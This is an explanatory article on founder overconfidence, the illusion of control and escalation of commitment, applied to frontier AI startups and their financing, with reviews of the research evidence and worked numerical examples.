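# Founder overconfidence and escalation of commitment in frontier AI startups

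## What are the three biases, and what is a frontier AI startup?

Overconfidence, the illusion of control and escalation of commitment are errors of judgment. Psychologists and economists have studied them for decades, mostly in students, managers and investors, and sometimes in founders. Overconfidence means overrating one's own performance, rank or knowledge. The illusion of control means overrating one's influence over outcomes that depend partly or wholly on chance or on other people. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action when the expected return no longer justifies it.

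These errors matter in AI because, since 2024, investors have given very large sums to young companies trying to build AI at or beyond the current limit of capability. A few well-known researchers usually lead each one. A founder who misjudges the odds can lose other people's money, and could also train or release a system more dangerous than the founder believed. Hardly anyone has measured the three biases in AI founders, so almost all the evidence comes from other settings, and applying it to AI companies is an inference.

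### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers long used "overconfidence" for several different mistakes. Moore and Healy separated them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), and most later work follows their division.

Overestimation is rating one's performance or chance of success too highly. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. Overplacement is wrongly believing oneself better than others, as when the student thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being surer that one's beliefs are accurate than the evidence allows. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. Those ranges contain the true answer less than half the time.

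It would be natural to assume that the three travel together, and plenty of researchers have assumed it. They don't. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores and yet believe they did worse than everyone else; on easy tasks they underestimate their scores and believe they did better. Moore and Healy explain the reversal without any appeal to vanity. Let $m$ be the score a person expected before the quiz and $y$ the gut feeling afterwards. A sensible estimate mixes the two:

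$$E = wm + (1-w)y$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is larger the less the person trusts the gut feeling. People know less about others' scores than about their own, so $w$ is larger when they estimate others. Suppose everyone expects 5 out of 10, the quiz is brutal, and everyone scores 2. With an accurate gut feeling and a weight of one third for herself, our student estimates her own score at 3. With a weight of two thirds for the others, she puts them at 4. She has overestimated herself and placed herself below her equals, all by reasonable arithmetic.

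Building frontier AI is hard. If the theory carried over from quizzes, it would predict that founders overrate their own chances without thinking themselves better than their rivals. It may well not carry over, since founders choose to compete and quiz-takers mostly do not. But the prediction shows why a finding of "overconfidence" means little until one knows which kind the researchers measured. By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of empirical studies looked at overestimation, 31% at overprecision and only 5% at overplacement. The most popular method also mixes two of them. Researchers ask, for example, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and how sure the person is, and someone who is too sure has overrated both her performance and her knowledge.

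Optimism is a general expectation of good outcomes, whether or not they depend on one's own ability. Studies of entrepreneurs often conflate it with overestimation, and the two are hard to separate in practice. A founder is optimistic if she expects chips to get cheaper and regulators to be friendly, and she is overestimating if she puts her own team's chance of success at 40% when it is 10%.

Both differ from a taste for risk. A founder who correctly puts the chance of success at 10% and starts the company anyway because the prize is enormous has not misjudged the odds. Both also differ from boldness, the readiness to act early and on a large scale, because a bold decision can rest on an accurate estimate. So even an expensive failure doesn't show that the founder was biased, since nine out of ten well-judged bets at 10% odds lose.

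### Control and commitment

Moore and Healy classify overrated control as a form of overestimation. It deserves a separate name because a founder can judge her own talent correctly and still overestimate how much it affects the outcome. Her team may be as good as she thinks, but the result depends on when a supplier delivers chips, what a larger rival releases in the spring, and whether a new training method works at all. No amount of determination will change whether the method works. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, people overrated their control mostly when they had little of it, and tended to underrate it when they had a lot.

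Escalation is harder to identify because it looks like perseverance from the outside. Suppose a company has spent $400 million on a model and finishing it will cost another $200 million. If the expected payoff is $150 million, the company should stop. If it is $300 million, the company should continue, even though the project as a whole will lose money. The table gives the total result in each case, in millions of dollars.

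| Expected payoff | Stop now | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −400 | −450 |
| 300 | −400 | −300 |

The $400 million doesn't matter in either case. It is a sunk cost, meaning money already spent that no later decision can recover, and all four results include it equally. If it were $4 million or $4 billion instead, the better choice in each row would be the same.

However, what the money bought can matter. If it bought a half-trained model that keeps missing its targets, the misses are evidence of a lower payoff, and the estimate should come down. The payoff is also only an expected value. A figure of $300 million might mean a one-in-ten chance of $3 billion, in which case most companies that rightly continue will end up with nothing.

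A founder could get the example wrong in at least two ways. One founder believes the payoff is $300 million when the evidence supports $150 million, so she continues because of a bad input, even though she does the sum correctly. Another accepts the $150 million but continues anyway so that the first $400 million will not have been "wasted". Both founders put more into a failing project, but better forecasts would help only the first. A third problem is what counts as payoff. If the finished system could harm people outside the company, the sum should subtract that harm, but the company has little financial reason to do so.

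### How a startup is governed

A few legal arrangements determine whether anyone can stop a founder who has miscalculated, and most of them are common to startups regardless of what they make.

Founders hold common shares, which they usually have to earn by staying for several years. Investors mostly buy preferred shares, which typically let them recover their investment first if the company is sold and veto a few large steps, such as selling the company or issuing new shares that rank above theirs. If investors have put in $1 billion on those terms and the company would now sell for $800 million, the founders would get nothing for their shares in a sale. The founders then have a strong financial reason to keep gambling, even if they aren't biased.

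Shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive and approves budgets and major deals. In a startup, the founders and investors negotiate over the board seats. A five-person board might have two founders, two investors and one independent director, who is neither an employee nor a representative of the founders or an investor. The independent director casts the deciding vote when the other four split evenly, so it matters who chooses that director.

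Super-voting shares can make the whole arrangement ornamental. These are shares with many votes each, often ten, which let the holder control a company while owning a small part of it. A founder who owns 20% of the shares, at ten votes apiece against one vote for everyone else's, has 71% of the votes. She can elect the directors whose job is to supervise her. (AI founders differ widely in how much of this power they hold.)

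A covenant is a promise in a financing contract that limits what the company may do, or gives the financier rights if the company breaks a condition. For example, a lender might require the borrower to keep six months' spending in the bank, and could demand early repayment if the balance falls below that. Covenants are most common in loans, but companies without revenue find it hard to borrow, so in young startups investors' vetoes impose many of the same limits.

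A tranche is one part of a financing that investors pay out or price separately from the rest. The word covers two practices with very different effects. In one, staged funding, investors decide on each part after new evidence has come in. For example, Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* says that biotech investors release money in tranches that depend on specific scientific results, and that they expect most drug candidates to fail.

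The other practice is to sell shares in quick succession at very different prices. Ineffable Intelligence, the company of the former Google DeepMind scientist David Silver, sold $11 million of shares at a valuation of about $55 million before the new money. Roughly a month later it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, more than 70 times as high, according to a Forbes article published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值* (2026). In such deals the early investor gets a cheap stake and the founder gets a headline valuation that helps with recruiting. A month leaves very little time for new evidence, so the word "tranche" in an AI financing does not necessarily mean that the money depends on passing a test.

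### The companies in late 2026

The press calls the research-first companies in this group "neolabs". Kotite and Rosenberg's *The Rise of NeoLabs* describes a neolab as a startup that pursues long-term technical breakthroughs, typically with founders from leading AI companies or universities.

Flapping Airplanes is a good example of a frontier AI startup. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector and their co-founder Aidan Smith started it in San Francisco in late 2025 to find ways of training AI with far less data and computing power. In January 2026 it raised $180 million at a reported valuation of $1.5 billion. In October it announced another $1 billion. The commonly cited $6 billion valuation comes from Bloomberg's reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026). The company has no product on sale. Stanciuc (2026) reported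 in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that it plans to sell its technology eventually and has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips.

None of this shows that the founders or their investors are overconfident, because the price could be fair for a small chance of a huge result. But a high price does affect control, since it lets a company raise a lot of money while giving up little ownership. If both valuations include the new money, investors bought 12% of the company in January and about 17% in October, which would leave almost three quarters of it with the founders, the staff and any earlier shareholders.

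Estimates of how many such companies exist vary widely. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture investor, has the largest count, with 119 neolabs that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Its analysis appeared in Chinese as 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis includes makers of humanoid robots and drug-discovery companies as well as labs that train general models, so the number trying to push the limit of general capability must be smaller. Kotite and Rosenberg, partners at the investment firm Radical Ventures, counted just over 40 companies and $40 billion earlier in 2026. Both totals average between $0.8 billion and $1 billion a company, which suggests that the two firms disagree mainly about which companies to include.

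Investors in neolabs have an interest in the category looking large and active. Radical itself led the $1.2 billion first round of Discovery Loop, the new company of Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page listed the round in early December 2026, citing the Financial Times. In May 2026, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a more independent but much narrower count, which names each company so that anyone can check it. He found twelve AI labs valued above $1 billion with no product on general sale. Together they had raised about $30 billion, at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. More than half of the money had gone to Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus.

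There seems to be no solid figure for how many of the wider group lack a product. Only 16 of the 119 companies in the Leonis data disclose any revenue. Others may have revenue they don't disclose, but Leonis judges that most of the group have yet to make sales and that some have no product. 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) reports that the data firm IT Juzi found at least nine AI companies that passed a $1 billion valuation within six months of their founding in 2026. Most had neither a product nor revenue, and only one, which sells robotic hands, was profitable.

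### Why failure is hard to see from outside

An ordinary software startup gets bad news early. It raises a few million dollars, puts something on sale, and within months knows whether customers stay. If they leave, the money runs out and the founder has to face investors who can read the same numbers. A neolab with $1 billion in the bank and spending of $200 million a year need not face anyone for five years. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), in *The Neolab Wild West*, tell fellow investors to expect much the same: neolabs raise $50 million to $500 million before they have revenue, and their backers must be comfortable waiting five to seven years for a commercial signal. (The writers work at NEA, a venture firm that invests in neolabs, so they are hardly trying to scare people off.)

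Long waits are normal in biotech too, but there regulators and clinical trials provide a series of public tests, so failures are visible. Leonis argues that neolabs have no equivalent. Each lab sets its own technical milestones, mostly keeps them private, and can choose which internal results to show investors. Outsiders mostly see inputs, such as who has joined, how much computing power the company has booked, and how fast its valuation has climbed. Using valuation as evidence is nearly circular, because investors' enthusiasm in one round helps justify a higher price in the next.

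Scientific papers could fill some of the gap, but mostly don't. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a paper or preprint (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). That sample is much broader than the neolabs, and the search left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the fairer demand that companies release enough code, data or model weights for others to check the results, wherever they write them up.

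Financing can still provide some evidence of how a startup is doing. Thinking Machines, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, reportedly sought money in late 2025 at a valuation of $50 billion, about four times its previous valuation, and did not complete the round. But it is hard to say what an outsider should have learned from that, since both the price and the refusal could have reflected investor sentiment. Having little to show publicly is not in itself a sign of failure either. Etzioni points out that OpenAI went seven years with little but research to show before it released ChatGPT in 2022. In 2021, an observer without access to its internal results would have had trouble distinguishing it from a company that was making no progress.

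## Are founders more overconfident than other people, and does it harm their companies?

Founders' own answers suggest that they tend to overrate their chances. It is less clear whether they do so more than other people, because the answer seems to depend on the kind of overconfidence and the comparison group. The evidence that overconfidence harms companies is weaker than is usually thought, and two large reviews found that companies with overconfident chief executives perform somewhat better on average. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small-business owners, students and the heads of established companies.

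### What founders say about their odds

*Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation* (Vörös, 2020) traces the belief in widespread founder overconfidence largely to one survey, reported in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988). In the spring of 1985, the survey covered 2,994 Americans who had become business owners in 1984 or 1985, all members of the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business association. About two thirds had started their business, and most of the others had bought one. Almost half were in retail. They had a lot at stake, since the median owner worked at least 60 hours a week.

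The owners estimated the odds of success, from 0 to 10 out of 10, first for their own business and then for "any business like yours".

| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds out of 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Share answering 7 or more | 81% | 39% |
| Share answering 10 | 33% | 11% |

About 68% rated their own odds above those of similar businesses, and only 5% rated them below. Earlier studies collected by Cooper and colleagues suggested that 50% to 71% of businesses close or change hands within five years.

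The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 looks like overplacement, but overplacement can't explain all of the owners' confidence, because their figure for similar businesses was also above the historical record. Of the 939 owners who called their own success certain, 280 said the same of any business like theirs. Those 280 thought that nobody in their trade could fail, which is closer to optimism than to overplacement.

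Cooper and colleagues also checked whether the owners with better prospects were the more hopeful ones. They took nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, starting capital and the number of partners. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves. So badly prepared owners were roughly as confident as well-prepared ones, which is hard to square with careful calculation. (Some of the nine had a mixed record as predictors, so ignoring them was not necessarily foolish.)

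The survey has weaknesses that affect all the work based on it. It did not define success. An owner who sells at a profit after three years has succeeded by most people's standards, but the survival studies would count her business as one that changed hands. The median owner had already been in business for a year, and the survey missed owners who had failed within months. People also tend to describe a choice more favorably once they have made it, as Cooper and colleagues point out, so the owners may have been more doubtful when they were deciding.

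Even if the result is correct, it may not apply to technology companies. Cooper and colleagues mention that high-technology firms seemed to survive much more often than the shops and service businesses that make up most of their sample. A frontier AI startup is also trying to do something far harder than stay in business.

### Comparing founders with managers

Showing that founders are more overconfident than other people requires a comparison group. Busenitz and Barney made the classic comparison in 1997, between founders and managers in large organisations. They focused on overprecision and found more of it in the founders. FORRT's *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study and marks it as successful. That replication, *Looking Upstream and Downstream in Entrepreneurial Cognition* by Canavati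 and colleagues (2016), used a wider and more recent survey.

The result may therefore be reliable, but its meaning is less clear. Vörös lists Busenitz and Barney among the researchers whose methods mix different kinds of overconfidence, and objects that such studies typically ask about matters unrelated to business. A founder who is much too sure of her general knowledge could still be careful about her cash flow.

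Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared founder chief executives with hired ones in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies. The founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and they more often issued earnings forecasts that turned out too high. They also held on to stock options in a way that implied they thought their companies were undervalued. However, founders who still run a listed company are rare successes. The sample leaves out those whose companies failed before listing, whether from overconfidence or for other reasons.

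The most direct measurements for ordinary founders come from a preliminary draft by Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?* They followed about 1,000 businesses in Utah for 13 months and compared the founders' forecasts of revenue growth with what happened. Founders who received no special help overestimated the next month's growth by 5%, which compounds to 80% over a year. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a survey of large firms, which did not overestimate on average.

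Yang and colleagues also asked founders for ranges that should contain the true growth figure 80% of the time. The founders' ranges were 21 percentage points narrower than their results warranted. An earlier study found a larger gap, 27.7 points, among the finance chiefs of major corporations. So the founders did worse than big companies on overestimation and, if anything, slightly better on overprecision. That doesn't fit well with Busenitz and Barney, although the two comparisons used very different questions and other researchers surveyed the finance chiefs.

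Their businesses were also tiny, with a median of two employees besides the founder, and polls regularly find people in Utah unusually optimistic. Forecasting next month's sales at a small firm is much easier than forecasting whether a new way of training AI will work. Moore and Healy's work on quizzes suggests there would be more overestimation on the harder task, but nobody seems to have tested this with founders of research labs.

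### Do people enter markets because they are overconfident?

Camerer and Lovallo tried to answer this in 1999 with a laboratory game. Players start with $10 and decide, without consulting each other, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. If there is room for four, the top four entrants receive $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant loses $10. Anyone who stays out keeps the $10. With nine entrants the gains and losses cancel out, and with ten the average entrant loses a dollar.

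Luck determines the players' ranking in half the rounds, and their scores on a quiz or a set of puzzles determine it in the other half. They learn these scores only after the last round. Players also guess how many others will enter, which lets researchers distinguish between two explanations for a crowded market. A player who expects six entrants and meets eleven has underestimated the number of competitors, while one who correctly expects eleven and enters anyway presumably thinks she will beat most of them.

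Camerer and Lovallo found that more players entered when skill determined the ranking than when chance did, and the players' guesses indicated that they had expected many others to enter. Entry was highest when players had volunteered for the experiment knowing that skill would count. They seem to have overlooked that the other players had volunteered for the same reason. Founders could make the same mistake in AI, where many of them come from the same few companies. Someone who is better than almost every other engineer in the world can still rank low among people selected in the same way. But this is an analogy, and the experiment has not held up well.

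Six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, ran the game again with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak signs of extra entry when skill counted. This time, volunteering for a contest of skill was associated with less entry. The women who volunteered scored lower than the men on the quiz, which covered sports and current events, and sensibly entered less often. In a second experiment, players added numbers, a task at which men and women did equally well, and the extra entry disappeared. One of the best-known findings in the field therefore depends on who plays and at what task, though it may still hold for groups of men, since mixed groups might behave differently.

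Other experimenters disagree about which kind of overconfidence leads people to enter markets. Vörös describes one set of games in which players entered because they overestimated themselves, and another in which they entered because they thought they were better than their rivals, which is called overplacement. In 2015, Cain, Moore and Haran proposed a way to reconcile these results, arguing that people crowd into markets that look easy, where overplacement is most common. By the same logic, a field that looks very hard should attract too few founders. The recent rush into frontier AI doesn't really test this, because plentiful funding could attract founders who don't overestimate how they compare with their rivals.

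### How rational founders can look overconfident

Sceptics argue that much of the evidence would look the same if founders had no bias. Their simplest argument is about selection. Suppose a business opportunity will lose $1 million. Half of the people who examine it estimate a profit of $1 million, and the other half estimate a loss of $3 million. The average estimate is correct, so the group as a whole is unbiased. But only the people who expect a profit start companies, so a researcher who interviews founders will find that all of them overestimated the opportunity by $2 million.

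These founders are still wrong and will still lose money, but the argument does not attribute their mistake to a personality trait that other people lack. If founders have a lasting tendency to overrate things, it will affect their next decision too. If they merely made the most optimistic guess about one market, good evidence should correct them. An especially careful founder would also allow for the selection in advance by asking why so many capable people had looked at the same idea and passed.

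The economists Benoît and Dubra argued in 2011 that most people in a group can say they are probably better than average without making a mistake. Suppose half of all new companies are strong and half are weak. No strong company has a crisis in its first year, but 40% of the weak ones do. After a year, 80% of all founders have had no crisis, and 50 out of every 80 of them run strong companies. Each of these founders can correctly put her chance of being in the better half at 62.5%, so 80% of all founders can correctly say they are probably above average.

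However, the average belief across all founders is still exactly 50%, because the remaining 20% know that their companies are weak. It therefore matters that Cooper and colleagues asked for odds and not just a ranking. Rational founders' own odds should average out to the odds for businesses like theirs, and 8.1 is well above 5.9. But the two averages can differ if some founders are missing. If the companies with a crisis had closed before the survey arrived, the remaining founders would average 62.5% and still be right. Most owners in the 1985 survey had already survived for many months, so this could explain part of the gap.

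Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, take the sceptical case furthest and call the overconfident entrepreneur "more or less a popular myth". They give three formal arguments that overconfidence is a poor explanation of why people start companies, though they do not deny that founders, like everyone else, can be overconfident.

One is that founders know things that researchers don't. Let $s$ be the chance of success, $V_s$ the gain from success and $V_f$ the (negative) result of failure. An outsider sees no reason to enter if

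$$sV_s + (1-s)V_f < 0$$

A founder with a 30% chance of gaining $10 million and a 70% chance of losing $6 million would lose $1.2 million on average. Suppose she first runs a test, such as a customer trial, that gives the right answer 80% of the time whether the idea is good or bad. If the result is positive, her chance of success rises to 63% and her expected gain is about $4.1 million. An outsider who doesn't know about the trial would think she was betting against the odds.

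Chwolka and Raith also show that overconfidence can keep people out of a market, because people who trust their own information too much overreact to bad news as well as good. Suppose a venture has the same payoffs and a 50% chance of success, but the founder's trial comes back negative. If the trial is right only 60% of the time, her chance of success is still 40% and she should go ahead, with an expected gain of $0.4 million. If she wrongly believes the trial is right 80% of the time, she will put her chance at 20% and give up.

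Their remaining argument, about base rates, is that even if overconfident people are more likely to start companies, it doesn't follow that most founders are overconfident. People can easily confuse the two claims. If 10% of people are overconfident, and 15% of them become founders compared with 5% of everyone else, then only a quarter of founders are overconfident.

### Checking forecasts against results

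The argument from private information can be tested. Information affects who starts a company, but well-informed founders should still be right on average, so about 63% of those who put their chances at 63% should succeed. The average answer in the 1985 survey would have been accurate only if roughly 81% of the businesses succeeded, but the historical record suggested that fewer than half would last five years under the same owner. This comparison isn't decisive because "succeed" is vague, but the gap is large.

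Yang and colleagues avoid that vagueness by studying forecasts of revenue, which is a number. They conclude that neither Benoît and Dubra's mechanism nor lasting private information can explain the overestimation they measured. Selection doesn't easily explain it either. Among businesses at least seven years old, the median monthly overestimate was still 4%. Selection could leave a founder too hopeful about whether her business was worth starting, but it is much harder to see why it would make her overestimate next month's revenue after she has seen more than eighty monthly results. The main results also held when Yang and colleagues paid for accurate forecasts.

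These founders seem to fail to learn partly because they misremember their errors. When Yang and colleagues asked founders how far off their past forecasts had been, the median answer was zero, and those who remembered smaller errors were more overconfident. So the researchers showed some founders, chosen at random, their real errors every month, but it didn't help. These founders could no longer misremember their errors, but blaming outside events for shortfalls was now associated with overestimation, which was not the case among founders who got no reminders.

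Another randomly chosen group received monthly prompts to write down hypotheses about their business and test them. Founders who put more effort into the testing overestimated less. Those who put more effort into the first step, explaining what made their business unique, became less confident in the accuracy of their forecasts but overestimated more. At an AI research startup, a test may cost tens of millions of dollars in computing and take a year, so founders can't repeat the exercise every month as they could at a small business.

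Overconfident founders also don't necessarily go out of business. Yang and colleagues argue that they work too many hours, which raises their accounting profits and helps them survive. The median founder thought that an extra hour of work gained her $3 after subtracting the value of her time, but after correcting for her overconfidence, it lost her $70. The founder bears this loss herself, so it doesn't show up in her company's accounts.

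### Does overconfidence harm the company?

One much-cited piece of evidence that overconfidence harms companies is *I think I can, I think I can* (Koellinger, Minniti and Schade, 2007), which used population surveys from 18 countries. The best predictor of whether someone was starting a business was the belief that they had the skills for it, and new businesses were less likely to survive in countries where this belief was stronger. But country averages can't show whether this is because overconfident people start bad companies or because some countries make it easy to start a company, so that more people do, feel capable of it, and fail.

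The best attempt to separate the kinds of overconfidence is *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 62 studies. It estimated the effects of overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in three phases of a venture, and found that the effects differed by type. *The Curse of Overconfidence*, a Smith School of Business article evidently about the same analysis, describes the phases as before, during and after launch. It reports only one clearly negative effect, which appeared after launch and usually only when founders were overprecise.

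That pattern makes sense. Before launch, extra confidence may help a founder to begin at all. Afterwards, her job is largely to respond to evidence, and overprecision directly interferes with that. Like the student estimating her quiz score, she has to mix what she expected with what she has since learned. The right weight on her forecast is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the typical error of her forecast and $\sigma_e$ that of the evidence. Say she expects 100 customers, a trial points to 40, and the two are equally reliable. Then $w$ is one half and she should now expect 70. If she believes her typical error is half its true size, $w$ rises to four fifths and she expects 88. She does revise her forecast in response to the evidence, but by 12 customers instead of 30. For a frontier AI startup with years of funding, most of the important decisions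 come after launch, so this kind of overconfidence would be the most worrying if the result carries over.

Research on chief executives is more favorable to overconfidence. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues, 2022), the largest meta-analysis, covered 199 studies and found that overconfident chief executives were on average good for their companies' performance. Strategic risk-taking explained part of the link, since overconfident chief executives took more risks and companies that took more risks did better. The link was generally stronger where chief executives had more freedom to act. A second meta-analysis, *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023), also found a positive relationship but described it as weak.

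These results are evidence against the view that overconfidence is simply bad for companies. How much they show about cause and effect depends on how researchers identify overconfident chief executives. Few chief executives will take a test, so researchers often use a method based on stock options, which the economists Malmendier and Tate introduced. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, say $10. If the shares trade at $20, she can make a large profit. Her salary, reputation and savings already depend on the company, so a prudent person would usually cash in some options early. An executive who keeps waiting presumably expects the price to keep rising, so researchers classify her as overconfident.

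This test works only after the share price has gone up. An equally overconfident executive whose shares have fallen to $5 has no profit to refuse, so the test can't identify her. The method therefore tends to find overconfidence in companies that have already done well. An executive who holds on to profitable options may also know something good about the company, in which case her confidence is justified and the later success is no surprise. Success also makes people confident, so performance could be causing the belief. Researchers can reduce these problems by controlling for past returns and looking only at later performance, but they can't easily remove them completely. The method hardly works at all in private startups, because founders usually hold shares that they can't freely sell.

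Survivorship could mislead in the same direction. Suppose 100 bold companies and 100 cautious ones each start with $10 million. Of the bold companies, 95 lose everything and five grow to $100 million each. Of the cautious ones, 50 lose everything and 50 grow to $25 million each. A study of the survivors would find the bold companies four times as valuable on average, even though the bold group as a whole shrank from $1 billion to $500 million and the cautious group grew from $1 billion to $1.25 billion. Studies of chief executives mostly begin once a company is established, after many of the failures have already happened.

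Miao and colleagues also describe researchers who expect overconfidence to produce either big wins or big losses, with no consistent effect on the average. A fund that owns shares in fifty companies might be happy with that, but an employee, or a lender who gets no share of the big wins, probably would not. The average also combines conflicting results. Among the studies that Miao and colleagues cite, overconfident chief executives made less accurate earnings forecasts, and their shareholders lost money after acquisitions.

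Overconfidence looks most useful for innovation. Galasso and Simcoe (2011) found that companies with overconfident chief executives produced patents that later patents cited more often. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) found that such companies obtained more patents and got more innovation from a given research budget, but only in innovative industries. Frontier AI is among the most innovative industries, so this may be the best argument for wanting an overconfident founder. But most companies in those studies had products and revenue to pay for research that failed. A neolab that bets its funding on one idea does not, and patent counts wouldn't include companies that ran out of money before they could patent anything.

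## Do founders overrate their control over events?

Some founders probably overrate their control over events, but nobody has measured this well. The experiment that made the illusion of control famous has mostly failed to replicate, and the participants in the best-known study of the illusion in new ventures were students answering questions about a company that none of them ran. Evidence from traders and inventors is more relevant, but it is correlational.

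### Langer's lottery

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the effect in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). She proposed that people carry habits from games of skill into games of chance. In a game of skill, people do better when they choose carefully, get to know the task, put in effort and size up the opponent. So she added those cues (choice, familiarity, involvement and competition) to games of pure luck to see whether people became more confident.

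Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe an experiment in which 53 office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. About half of the workers chose their own card, and the experimenter gave each of the others a card matching one that somebody had chosen. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked each worker to name a price for selling the ticket back. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

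The other experiment tested the effect of involvement. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers over several days, while the rest learned all three at once. Langer then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers slowly, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the rest. This result is the more worrying one when applied to founders, because people turned down a better bet.

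### How well the effect has held up

The price someone asks for a lottery card is a poor measure of what they believe about its odds. A worker who chose her card may ask for more because she likes the player on it, or because she imagines how she would feel if she sold it and it won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) raise both objections in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, and they ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing makes people feel more likely to win.

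Being able to choose hardly ever made people feel more likely to win when it didn't improve their odds. In the first seven experiments, people either picked lottery numbers or colors or received them at random, then rated their chances or bet real money. The two groups' ratings and bets were almost the same. People did feel more likely to get what they wanted when choosing improved their odds, so the questions could detect a difference.

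In some later experiments, which hid a prize in one of several boxes, people who chose their own box did seem to favor it. Klusowski and colleagues attribute this to false beliefs people held before choosing, rather than to an illusion of control. For example, a few people might wrongly believe that the middle box is luckier. If they can choose, they take that box and rate it highly. If the experimenter assigns boxes at random, most of them get a different box and don't rate it as highly.

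In their last experiment, they told people that three boxes had equal chances and counted how many still gave unequal chances. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,064 people.

| Share giving unequal chances | Klusowski and colleagues | Monson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After choosing a box | 19% | 22% |
| After receiving a random box | 36% | 22% |
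| Before either | 24% | 21% |

Around a fifth of people hold a false belief about the boxes, and choosing a box doesn't make that belief more common. Monson and colleagues found that superstition predicted the belief much better than choosing a box did. People who thought, for example, that horoscopes are right too often to be coincidence were more likely to hold it.

Doubts about Langer's result go back decades. The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who failed in all four attempts to reproduce it and related results. Economists have also had little success finding the effect. In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) let some players trigger the outcome of a gamble themselves, and it made no difference to the risks they took.

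Clark and Wohl defend part of Langer's original idea. Real lottery players choose birthdays and avoid runs like 1-2-3-4-5-6, so a belief that some numbers are special already guides their choices, and Langer treated choice as only one cue among several. The recent experiments provide much less evidence about involvement, familiarity and competition, and founders have plenty of all three.

The effect of early success on the illusion of control has replicated better than the effect of choice. In a companion study, Langer and Roth had people guess 30 coin tosses, secretly fixed so that everyone got 15 right. Those whose wins came early thought they were better guessers. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the study online with 289 people. Early winners expected about six more correct guesses in the next 100 tosses than late winners did,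 and remembered winning about 1.5 more of the 30. Eben and colleagues call this a successful replication with a smaller effect. That seems slightly generous, because they compared early and late winners on five questions and only the one about memory passed their corrected test of significance. Still, an AI founder whose first few training methods worked at a previous employer has had a similar run of early wins, and it has probably led her to overestimate her own influence at least a little.

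### When people really do have control

If an experimenter gives people no control and asks how much they have, any mistake will be an overestimate, because they can't have less than none. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also studied people who had a lot of control, and found that they underestimated it.

*The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) summarizes an experiment in which people clicked a mouse to change the color of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and got it about right at 100%.

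Most of this follows from the arithmetic of the student's quiz score. Suppose people expect a click to work half the time and give that expectation a weight of one third. When clicks work 15% of the time, they will estimate 27%. When clicks work 85% of the time, they will estimate 73%. They need no special wish to feel powerful. (The arithmetic would also give 83% at full control, so it doesn't explain why people were accurate there. Perhaps a mouse that works every time is just easy to recognize.)

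*Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* requires caution because of questions about one co-author, Francesca Gino. Harvard's governing board revoked her tenure in May 2025 after an investigation into alleged research misconduct, as GBH News reported in *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies wrongdoing, according to Poets&Quants' *After Losing Tenure Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). Her co-author Don Moore wrote on the paper's Many Co-Authors page that Gino had handled all the data files. He also reported that a new, direct replication of the second of the paper's three studies largely reproduced its results. The finding is probably sound, since it agrees with the other studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, but the replication deserves more trust than the original data.

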